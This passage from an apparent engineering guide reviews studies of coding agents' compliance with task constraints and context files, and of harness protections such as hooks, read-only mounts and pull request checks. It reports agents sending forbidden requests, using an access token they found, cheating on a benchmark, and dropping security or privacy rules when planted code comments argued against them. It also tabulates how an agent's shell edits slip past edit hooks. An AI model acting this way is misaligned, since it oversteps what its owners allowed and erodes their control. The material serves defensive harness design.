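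### From 69% of items to 19% of tasks

An ANCHOR task has about 9.6 items on average (2,836 constraints plus 600 relations, divided by 358 tasks). Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69.0% of all items. If every task had 9.6 items and the agent had an independent 69% chance of passing each one, it would pass every item in about 3% of tasks (0.69^9.6). The earlier estimate of 6% left out the relations.

The actual figure of 19.0% is higher partly because the items overlap. An agent that meets two constraints automatically passes a "both" relation between them, so the relation adds no further chance of failure.

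Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes 95% of items in a quarter of tasks and 60% in the rest. Its average is still about 69%, but with 9.6 independent items per task it would pass every item in about 16% of tasks, almost all of them easy ones. Differences in the number of items have a similar effect. If half the tasks had 4 items and half had 15, an agent with a constant 69% pass rate would pass every item in about 11.5% of tasks.

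The strict score doesn't measure how serious a violation is. Leaving one command out of the final report prevents a perfect result just as breaking a public interface does. The score can also penalize the right decision, because an agent that correctly violates a lower-priority constraint to satisfy a higher-priority one still fails the item for the constraint it violated.

An agent can also get a perfect result without a working fix. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 43.6% of tasks and met every item in 19.0%, but these may be partly different tasks. Zhu and colleagues break down perfect results by whether the agent solved the task only for the other 18 combinations, so the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 did both is unknown. Among those 18, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode did both most often. It solved 36.3% of tasks and met every item in 13.8% of those, or about 5% of all tasks.

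Some constraints may be impossible to meet. Five engineers reviewed the constraints in 50 tasks and judged that 94% could be met without preventing a fix. If the other 6% were spread randomly across the benchmark, about 39% of tasks would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower if these constraints tend to occur in the same tasks, but even an ideal agent might not reach 100%.

### Successive changes to one codebase

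Most benchmarks start each task from code that developers wrote, but an agent that maintains a project also has to build on its own earlier changes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these two starting points using SWE-Maintain, which contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. Each agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own.

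The study covers five coding systems, each tested with both GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The last two rows of the table split the comparison by whether the agent's own code had passed the tests for the earlier changes before the new task began.

| Result | From the developers' code | From the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the new task | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| Solved it with all earlier tests passing | 33.6% | 19.6% |
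| Same measure, where the agent's code had passed the earlier tests | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Same measure, where the agent's code had already failed them | 23.7% | 1.9% |

The developers' code passed every earlier test, so the 12-point difference between the first two rows of the first column consists of changes that solved the new task but broke something that had worked. These regressions make up about a quarter of all the changes that solved the task. The agents couldn't see the tests that detected them, whereas a real project would normally include its earlier tests in the repository and could have the agent run them.

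Agents did worse when starting from their own code mainly because earlier work was already failing, as it was in 68% of cases. Many of these failures were unfinished tasks rather than regressions, and in 28% of them the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. A team that requires passing tests before a merge wouldn't normally build on such work, so the third row is more relevant to it. In that row, agents did about as well from their own code as from the developers'. The simplest precaution is to wait until the previous task passes all its tests before assigning the next one.

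Code that passes its tests may still have weaknesses. In one sequence, the agent first had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developers defined the affected names once for the whole module, but the agent changed only the lines that the task used. It later failed a task when starting from its own code that it could solve when starting from the developers' code. Such cases were too rare to put the agent at a measurable disadvantage on average, but the median fix was only 17 lines long and each sequence had only three changes.

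*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) follows agents through longer sequences. Over three to eight stages, an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it, without knowing what later stages will require. One program searches only Python files at first, then has to support JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program has to rewrite much of it later.

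The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed all the tests for both the current and earlier stages at 14.8% of stages. No model completed an entire problem. With the earlier stages' tests excluded, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages, so failures on those tests account for much of the difficulty but not all of it.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured "structural erosion", the tendency for complexity to collect in a few functions. They give each function a weight:

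weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with complexity 20 has a weight of 200. Suppose the rest of the program is ten 25-line functions with complexity 4. Each has a weight of 20, so together they also have a weight of 200, and erosion is 50%.

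Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was about twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories. Prompts that asked for better quality made the initial code cleaner but didn't slow its decline. They also raised the cost per stage by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

Asking an agent for small additions to an established codebase that passes its tests therefore looks safer than having it develop a program over many stages. SlopCodeBench doesn't show that erosion caused the later failures, since the requirements also grew. Tests don't detect growing complexity, so someone should periodically review the code's structure on longer projects.

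### A worked task description

The following request for a fictional billing program covers one bug and states limits that someone can check afterwards.

```text
Bug: the CSV export splits an invoice into two records when its note
contains a line break.
Wanted: one record per invoice, with the note unchanged when Python's
csv module reads the file back.
```

Permitted paths
- Edit only src/billing/export/, tests/export/ and CHANGELOG.md.

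Preserve
- Keep the signature of write_invoices(), the column order and the
  header names. Other services read these files.
- Add no dependencies.
- Keep the diff under 80 lines, excluding tests. If this conflicts with
  preserving the file format, preserve the format.

Before changing anything in `src/`, the agent should add a test that reproduces the bug and run it to confirm that it fails. After fixing the bug, the agent should run the new test, then `tests/export/`, then the full test suite.

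The agent should stop and ask if the new test passes on the unfixed code, the fix needs a file outside the permitted paths, an existing test would have to change, or the full suite still fails after two attempts to repair it.

Finish when the full suite passes and the changelog has an entry.
Report the files changed and the result of each test command.
```

The permitted paths include the changelog because the project requires an entry for each fix. If the request had allowed only the export directory, the agent would have had to break one rule to follow another. The sentence about other services explains why the format matters more than a short diff, which may help if the agent meets a conflict that the request doesn't cover.

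The diff shows whether the agent stayed within the permitted paths, added a dependency or changed an existing test. A test can compare the column order and headers with the old ones. A reviewer needs the trajectory to check the order of work.

The stopping conditions have the least evidence to support them. Only five of ANCHOR's 2,836 constraints concern asking the user before going ahead, and agents in RepoComplianceBench almost never declined a task that the project's rules prohibited. Even if the agent never stopped to ask, a reviewer should therefore check whether any of these conditions arose, for example by looking for edits to existing tests.

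## Telling the agent the rules

A rule that applies to every task, such as the changelog requirement in the billing example, shouldn't depend on someone remembering to type it into each request. Teams usually put such rules in a context file. In experiments so far, these files have had little measurable effect on whether the agent's code works, but they do change how the agent approaches the task. Agents still miss many of the instructions in them.

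### How a context file reaches the model

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) describes how the tested versions of Claude Code load context files. They read the CLAUDE.md in the repository's root directory when a session starts, and a CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory when the agent works there. They don't read AGENTS.md by default, so a team that keeps its rules in that file has to import them by adding the line `@AGENTS.md` to CLAUDE.md.

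A large repository may have several such files. In the Agentic AI Foundation's guide *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, Kearns (2026) explains that when instructions conflict, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence, and the user's explicit request overrides them all. Harnesses differ in how they find and combine the files, so a team needs to test how its own agent does this. Loading a file adds its rules to the prompt but doesn't enforce them, so the model may not follow them.

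*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of about 2,300 context files. Most cover implementation details (69.9%), architecture (67.7%) and commands for building and running the project (62.3%). Only 14.5% mention security, and the same share mention performance. The files collected for the paper itself had a median length of 638 words, and the longest had more than 16,000.

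A context file might help the agent solve more tasks, for example by giving it a build command it would otherwise have to guess. It might also get the agent to follow rules that don't affect whether the code works. These effects are separate, and most of the early experiments tested only for the first.

### Does the file raise task success?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this question, CTXBench, because the popular repositories in older benchmarks have no context files. It contains 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had added a context file. Four agents attempted each task without a file, with a file generated by the agent's own set-up command, and with the developers' file. The table shows the share of tasks they solved.

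| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. The developers' files did beat the generated ones by about 4 percentage points (the paper's figure of 7% is relative), but with a p-value of 0.038, that result wouldn't be significant after a strict correction for the four comparisons in the analysis. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested generated files on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, where average success hardly changed.

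Generated files raised the average cost of running the agents by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and the developers' files raised it by about 19% on CTXBench.

The conclusion of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* is worded differently across versions. In one abstract on the ICLR conference website, Gloaguen and colleagues state that context files "tend to reduce task success rates". In another abstract there, they report "no improvement", and in the current version they conclude that the files do not generally improve success. InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* covered an early version and reported that the files may often hinder agents. The current data don't support that claim, because they show no clear effect in either direction.

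The extra cost came partly from agents following the instructions in the files. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files when they had a context file. Removing the testing instructions from generated files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant effect on success.

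Most of the generated files contained overviews of the repository, but these didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner. They probably repeated what an agent could learn from the existing documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted that documentation, generated files improved performance by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A poorly documented project may therefore benefit more from a generated file. InfoQ quotes a developer who objects that private codebases contain far more knowledge that a model can't infer than the small public projects in the study do. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

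*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used newer models and varied how they received the information. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python repositories, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 plus two more. Each agent tried each task three times in each of three conditions, for 288 usable runs.

| Agent | No context | Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | Topic pages to open when needed |
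|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The differences are small, but the study could have missed a substantial effect. According to Khatri's own simulation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-percentage-point difference, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly 120–200 tasks.

Khatri examined runs that had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token in advance, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. In another, the agent found the relevant rule in the code but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge that a context file could supply. This fits the cases he describes, though he didn't test context files written for particular tasks.

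### Why the findings on efficiency differ

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that context files make agents faster. They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without an AGENTS.md file. The file reduced the median running time by 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens by 16.58%. They inspected 50 results to rule out empty or trivial changes, but didn't otherwise evaluate whether the code was correct.

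These savings don't directly contradict the higher costs in Gloaguen and colleagues' study, because the two studies measured different things. Output tokens, the text the model writes, were only a small part of what it processed. The median number of input tokens rose by 3.4% with the file, so a run can finish sooner without costing less.

The tasks and context files differed too. Lulla and colleagues used only context files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose, and only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files. The original changes behind CTXBench averaged about 119 lines, and the largest had almost 2,000. A context file might save the agent some exploration on a small change and prompt extra testing on a larger one, but neither study tested this explanation.

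Khatri suggests that the cause may be a difference between model families, describing one study as based on Codex and the other on Claude. But two of Gloaguen and colleagues' four agents ran in Codex, and one of those used GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model that Lulla and colleagues used. Khatri's other suggestion is a more convincing explanation of differences in task success. A context file can change the result only on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and those tasks vary by agent. On six of the 15 tasks that both of his agents attempted, exactly one agent had mixed results.

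Tests of task success can also miss the main benefit of a context file, because they don't check whether the agent followed rules such as the one on changelog entries. In SWE-CC, a local rules file improved compliance but barely changed resolve rates, and RepoNorm's guidance also helped mostly with contribution work. A team that looked only at functional tests could easily have discarded either one.

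Khatri found a possible example in opshin, a compiler whose AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the entire suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it in the prompt. The difference could be due to chance, because it comes from four tasks and Khatri noticed it only after running the experiment.

### Do agents follow the file in real projects?

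Voria and colleagues looked for evidence of compliance in agents' past work. They collected 621 distinct versions of context files and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories. They then matched each commit to the version of the file in force at the time.

A language model extracted 14,902 instructions from the snapshots, but Voria and colleagues could evaluate only about one in seven.

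| Stage | Instructions left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 | |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 | Guidance that a reader has to infer |
| Describes a concrete action | 8,726 | Statements that don't call for any particular behaviour |
| Leaves evidence in the changed files | 6,552 | Instructions such as "run the linter" |
| Has a working check | 4,123 | Instructions for which no script met the acceptance criteria |
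| Applies to at least one commit | 2,053 | Instructions about kinds of file that no relevant commit touched |

To create the checks, a second model wrote ten scripts for each instruction and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and another script gave the same results on most of those pairs.

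On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. They followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. This split is partly unavoidable, because the median instruction applied to just three commits, and 26.3% of instructions applied to only one. But when Voria and colleagues kept only the instructions with at least five applicable commits, agents still followed 86.2% of them either every time or never.

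The next table shows the categories with at least 35 evaluated instructions.

| Category | Instructions evaluated | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Quality | 37 | 63.5% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
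| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

When the researchers required more commits per instruction, only the gap between implementation details and testing remained significant. The low figure for development process, which includes commit and branching conventions, may be real, but too few of those instructions had enough commits to confirm it. Security instructions averaged 58.6%, but there were only 18 of them.

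Average compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. When the researchers required more evidence, Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained, but its lead over Codex did not. These figures are a weak basis for choosing an agent because the repositories and the mix of instructions also differed between agents. The commits come from the AIDev dataset, so they probably reflect agents from 2025.

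The checks introduce considerable error. When one of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3%) implemented their instruction correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example in the context file as a literal requirement. A script that requires one particular filename will fail almost every commit, which makes it look as if agents never follow the instruction. Other scripts are too lenient and report compliance whenever they find no violation. Both faults push results towards the extremes, so some of the split between "always" and "never" may come from the scripts. Voria and colleagues call their non-compliance rate a minimum, but the true rate could be lower because some scripts are too strict.

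The unit of measurement may have a similar effect. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of following a naming rule each time it writes a new function. If a commit adds ten functions and passes only when all of them comply, it will pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In a small sample, every commit could fail, making it appear that the agent never follows the rule.

### Does the layout of the file matter?

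McMillan checked each function for compliance with a rule that no model would follow by accident. The context file required every new or modified function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. Without the file, agents wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions.

The experiment covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects. Most used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do one of five tasks on a website template. McMillan varied four features of the context files to see whether any affected compliance.

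| Feature | Settings | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Five positions from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

Length, contradiction, position and number of files had no detectable effect. The evidence against an effect is strongest for length and contradiction, where a separate statistical analysis favoured no effect over a real one. For position and number of files, the experiment can't exclude differences of up to about six points.

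The contradiction experiment shows only that adding a ban on ordinary comments inside functions, in a second file, didn't reduce compliance with the original rule. Contradictions may still be harmful, since an agent that wrote `// @tracked` broke the ban.

The task had a much larger effect than the layout. Agents included the comment in 84.4% of functions when they built a button, 71.3% when they built an analytics page and 45.1% when they reorganized an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task mainly involved changing existing code, so it's unclear whether that caused its low score.

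### Compliance within a session

McMillan also found that compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions. Each additional function was associated with about 5.6% lower odds (an odds ratio of 0.944). Odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of non-compliance, so this doesn't mean the compliance rate fell by 5.6 percentage points.

Suppose the first function has an 80% chance of containing the comment. The odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For the second function, the odds are 4 × 0.944 = 3.78, and the probability is 3.78 / (1 + 3.78), or 79.1%. The eleventh function comes ten steps after the first, so its odds are 4 × 0.944¹⁰ = 2.25, which gives a probability of 69.2%. By the twenty-first, the probability has fallen to 55.8%.

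Real sessions didn't follow such a smooth curve. About two-thirds of the sessions with a context file had at least one omission, and the first typically came at the fourth function. The agent still added the comment to 55.0% of the functions after that. The trend was flat on average when agents added a login system but steep for the analytics page, where the odds ratio was 0.831 per function. At that rate, an 80% chance of a comment on the first function would fall to about 39% by the eleventh.

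McMillan hadn't planned this analysis and treats the result as exploratory. The trend went in the same direction on a second codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6, which makes a fluke less likely. The cause is unknown. The agent may gradually lose track of the rule, or it may write different kinds of code later in the session. On the analytics page, for example, compliance fell sharply in files that define interface components and stayed high in files that define pages and layouts.

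The `// @tracked` rule is a deliberately trivial test. It takes no judgment to understand, applies to every function and leaves evidence a program can detect. An agent can fail in more ways at the many real rules that apply only in certain situations or require an action at a particular moment, such as running the full test suite before reporting completion. But an agent may take a rule with an obvious purpose more seriously than one that requires an arbitrary comment. The 60–68% compliance rates in the table therefore don't predict how often an agent will follow any other rule.

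The experiment also tracked only one rule at a time. The amount of surrounding text, up to 500 lines, made little difference to whether the agent followed that rule, but the experiment did not test how many rules an agent can follow at once. Each session ran from a single request, without the follow-up messages of ordinary use. In longer conversations, the harness may summarize earlier text or reload the rules, which could make the decline worse or better.

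### Deciding what goes in the file

1. **Find out what the agent gets wrong without help.** Run it on some recently closed issues with no context file, and list the project rules it breaks. Add corrections that reviewers have had to make repeatedly. A rule that the agent already follows nearly every time doesn't need a line in the file.

2. **Turn rules into checks where a program can decide them.** Formatting, banned imports and the pattern of a commit message all qualify. The context file then needs only the command that runs the check. Kearns gives the same advice and warns that the file should never be the only thing preventing an invalid change. That applies especially to dangerous actions, which need permissions or hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points).

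3. **Write the remaining rules so that the agent has nothing to guess.** State when the rule applies, what to do, and the exact path or command. One of Kearns's examples comes from Kubo, a file-sharing program written in Go. Its AGENTS.md requires `make build` because the standard command, `go build`, leaves out settings that the project needs. An experienced Go programmer could easily choose the wrong one.

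4. **Leave out what the agent can find or already knows.** This includes directory listings, summaries of the README and advice such as "write clean code". An overview is worth trying if the project has little other documentation. Never include passwords or other secrets. Be specific about testing, because a general instruction to test thoroughly can raise costs without improving the result.

5. **Confirm that the harness loads the file.** A temporary rule as arbitrary as `// @tracked` works well for this. If the comment never appears over several runs, the file probably isn't reaching the model. Repeat the test for any files in subdirectories.

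6. **Measure each important rule with and without the file.** Suppose an agent adds a changelog entry in 8 of 20 tasks without the rule and in 17 of 20 with it. The line is clearly useful, but the remaining failures justify a check as well. If the figures are 19 and 20, the line is probably unnecessary. Include some tasks that require many new functions, since a short task may not reveal omissions that begin later.

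7. **Maintain the file as carefully as the build settings.** *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating context files like configuration, and describes a review tool whose actual number of rules no longer matched the number in its own header. Change the file in the same pull request as the command or path it mentions, and delete rules that no longer affect the agent's work.

For the fictional billing program, the results of this sorting might look like this:

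| Candidate rule | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lines under 100 characters | Formatter | A program can fix it every time |
| Code in `core/` must not import from `web/` | Automated check | A program can detect every violation |
| Add a changelog entry for each change in behaviour | Context file and automated check | The agent has to write the entry, and a program can detect a missing one |
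| New export formats must clean customers' notes with `clean_note()` | Context file, with a test for each format | The agent has to recognize when the rule applies |
| Never change the production database | Permissions | One violation could destroy data |
| Use meaningful variable names | Nowhere | The model already knows this |

The file itself could then be short:

```text
Run tests with `make test`, not `pytest`. The Makefile also starts the
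test database. While working, run only the tests for the module you are
changing. Run the full suite once before you finish.
```

Do not edit src/billing/generated/. Change schemas/invoice.json instead,
then run `make schema`.

If a change affects what users see, add an entry under "Unreleased" in
CHANGELOG.md.

When you add an export format, pass customers' notes through clean_note(),
as src/billing/export/csv.py does. Uncleaned notes can break the import
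in customers' accounting software.

Run `make check` before you finish. It covers formatting and imports.
```

The instruction about notes names an existing file to copy and gives a reason, which may help the agent recognize related cases, such as a new report that includes the same notes. Of the rules here, this one most needs a reviewer's attention, because tests for the known formats won't catch a new format added without its own test.

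## Setting up the harness so that rules hold

A line in a context file only affects how often an agent attempts a forbidden action. The harness and the operating system can enforce a rule in code by refusing the action whenever the agent attempts it. Enforcement needs a rule that a program can apply, so it works for "never write to this folder" but not for "follow the existing design".

### A rules file compared with a gate

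In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a rules file of about 300 words and a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a mock online service. The gate used a fixed list and no model. Dhuri turned off permission prompts in Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode, and gave them small tasks that each contained a temptation, such as a destructive shortcut or instructions planted in a file.

With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file, the same kinds of request reached the service seven times.

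Three attempts against two is far too little to show whether the file helped. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri also never tested the rules file without the gate on these tasks. The one hint of an effect is that in all five relevant runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found, while with the file it tried this once and the gate blocked the request.

The file also lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests for ordinary coding tasks from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the scores of the other three agents tested changed by less than 2.5 points. One line of the file required a special key for any operation a caller might repeat, and another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI added the key where the task hadn't mentioned one, which the file arguably supports. So the same text can produce different behaviour in different agents, whereas the gate applies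 the same list to all of them.

Written rules are also less reliable when they conflict with values the model acquired in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, March 2026) tested three models by giving them a rule in AGENTS.md and then 12 coding requests in a row. Some rules put usefulness, convenience or speed ahead of privacy or security, and others did the reverse. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued against the rule.

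The agents most often broke rules that opposed privacy or security. GPT-5 mini had a rule that favoured speed over a repeated security check. Under pressure from the comments, it broke the rule more often as the session went on, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted from a rule to export personal data without anonymizing it, but almost only when the comments were present. The agents mostly followed rules that protected privacy or security, although Grok Code Fast 1 broke a privacy rule under pressure.

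The tests used small models, small codebases and rules deliberately written as either-or choices. Some owners would also be glad if an agent refused to write a password into the code. But the results suggest that anyone who can add comments to a repository may be able to weaken its owners' instructions.

### One rule in four places

Suppose the fictional billing program has a top-level folder, `migrations/`, containing scripts that change the structure of its database. The old scripts have already run on existing databases, so editing one could give new databases a different structure. The owners' rule is "never edit files under migrations/".

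The first place for it is the context file:

```text
Never edit files under migrations/. If a task needs a change there,
stop and ask.
```

The second is a hook that the harness runs before each edit. This simplified version leaves out the input and output format, which depends on the harness:

```python
from pathlib import Path

ROOT = Path("/work/billing").resolve()
PROTECTED = (ROOT / "migrations").resolve()

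def before_edit(path):
    target = (ROOT / path).resolve()
    if target.is_relative_to(PROTECTED):
        return "deny", "migrations/ is read-only. Stop and ask."
    return "allow", ""
```

The calls to `resolve()` turn each path into its real location, so a link from another folder doesn't hide the destination.

The third is a read-only mount. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment that sees only the folders its owner attaches, or mounts. Here the project is writable but `migrations/` is not:

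```bash
docker run \
  -v "$PWD:/work/billing" \
  -v "$PWD/migrations:/work/billing/migrations:ro" \
  agent-image
```

The fourth is an automated check on the pull request:

```bash
changed=$(git diff --name-only origin/main...HEAD -- migrations/) || exit 1
if [ -n "$changed" ]; then
  echo "Changed under migrations/: $changed"
  exit 1
fi
```

The first `exit 1` makes the check fail if Git can't compare the branches. Without it, an error could look like an empty list of changes.

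| What the agent does | Context file | Hook before edits | Read-only mount | Pull request check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a migration with the file tool | Makes it less likely | Blocks it | Blocks it | Catches it |
| Rewrites a migration with a shell command | Makes it less likely | Misses it | Blocks it | Catches it |
| Runs a formatter on the whole project | May not help | Misses it | Blocks changes to the folder | Catches it |
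| Uses the shell to edit a migration, run it and restore the file | Makes it less likely | Misses it | Blocks the edit | Misses it |
| Records a change in Git without writing to the folder | Makes it less likely | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Runs an existing migration on a live database | Doesn't cover it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A hook can also inspect shell commands and block any that contain `migrations/`. It would still miss the formatter, whose command doesn't include the folder's name, and it would block commands that only read a migration.

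The mount is the strongest protection during the run, as long as the agent can't change the container's settings. The pull request check covers everything that would enter the main code, but the owners have to make it required and prevent the agent's pull request from changing it. The context file is still useful because an agent that knows the rule is less likely to spend half an hour on a solution that needs a forbidden edit.

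As worded, the rule also bans new migrations, which many features need. The hook and the pull request check could allow new files and block changes to existing ones, but a read-only folder blocks both.

None of the four protects a live database. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked for a migration command that also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automatic approval allowed the command because the user had requested exactly that. The paper's own system gave the approver a short report of the command's actual effects, which showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver blocked the command, and the agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. A sandbox produced each report in about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

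### What each part of the harness can guarantee

| Part | What it can guarantee | What it only makes likelier | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools offered | The agent can't call a tool that isn't there | The agent uses file tools that have built-in checks | A shell can do most of what the missing tool did |
| Output limits | No reply or tool result exceeds a set length | The model keeps enough room to finish | The cut removes a rule or ends a reply too early |
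| Memory and summaries | Text that the harness restores word for word stays in the prompt | The model follows that text | A summary omits a rule and nothing restores it |
| Permission rules | The harness refuses any tool call that matches a ban | A person or classifier notices other dangerous actions | Allow rules are too broad, or people approve by habit |
| Sandbox | Programs inside can't write or connect where it forbids | An accident does limited damage | Everything inside remains exposed, including any passwords |
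| Hooks | A check runs at a set point and can refuse the action | The agent corrects an error that the hook reports | The action doesn't trigger the hook, or the hook has a bug |
| Retry limits | The run stops after a set number of blocks or failures | The agent tries a different approach | The first attempt does the harm |

These guarantees assume that the harness works as designed and that the agent can't edit its configuration.

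### Tools, output limits and retries

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness whose file tools refuse to overwrite a file that the agent hasn't read. After an edit to a Python file, the harness checks the file for errors such as undefined names and shows the agent the results. When the researchers replaced the file tools with only a shell, models that were good with shell commands still worked effectively at a much lower cost, but the built-in checks were gone. A team that chooses a shell-only harness to save money needs to put its protections somewhere else, such as in a sandbox.

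Removing an agent's shell may reduce its performance less than one would expect. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code usually solved 35 or 36 of 45 difficult tasks, and that its score without the shell was within one task of that. The sample is small, however, and an agent without a shell usually can't run the project's tests, so it would break any rule that requires running them.

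Output limits apply to the model's replies and to the results of its tools. When a reply from Qwen3.8-27B reached the length limit in Claude Code, the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its runs on a set of about 445 tasks ended when a reply reached the limit. All but one of those runs failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

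Shortening old tool results can help when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a package that did this and also interrupted repeated failures. When the window was limited to 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 72 of 169 tasks with the package and 43 without it. At 262,144 tokens, the gap almost disappeared. The experiment doesn't show which part of the package helped.

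Lewis's package never shortens the user's request, so rules stated there stay intact. But a contribution guide that the agent opens with a tool counts as a tool result, so the package could cut out its middle.

A retry limit can count either repeated actions or refusals. Fan and colleagues' harness looks for identical calls and reminds the agent to change its approach. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests that weren't all identical, so such a check could have missed them. Claude Code's automatic approval counts refusals. After three in a row or 20 in a session, it hands decisions back to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

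### Rules that disappear from summaries

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what the harness's summaries of long sessions leave out. In one benchmark, agents rebuilt a program under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary and 1.93 by the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the harness had asked for summaries that kept the user's constraints.

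The researchers also studied 44 real sessions containing 269 user constraints. The first summary after a constraint omitted 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover an omitted build requirement from the files it has already written, but a request not to touch a folder may appear only in the conversation.

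An agent may still follow a rule that is missing from its summary, and the study of real sessions didn't measure violations. In the benchmark, cheating began before the first summary, so rules lost in summaries can't explain why it started.

The harness can reduce the problem by keeping the original request word for word, as Fan and colleagues' harness does. A user can also put a lasting prohibition in the context file, if the harness reloads that file after each summary. Saving the full conversation for the agent to consult seems less useful, because Fan and colleagues found that models rarely retrieved the stored text. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent that doesn't know what was removed has little reason to look for it. Hooks, permission rules and sandboxes keep working whatever the summary omits.

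### Permission rules and approval by habit

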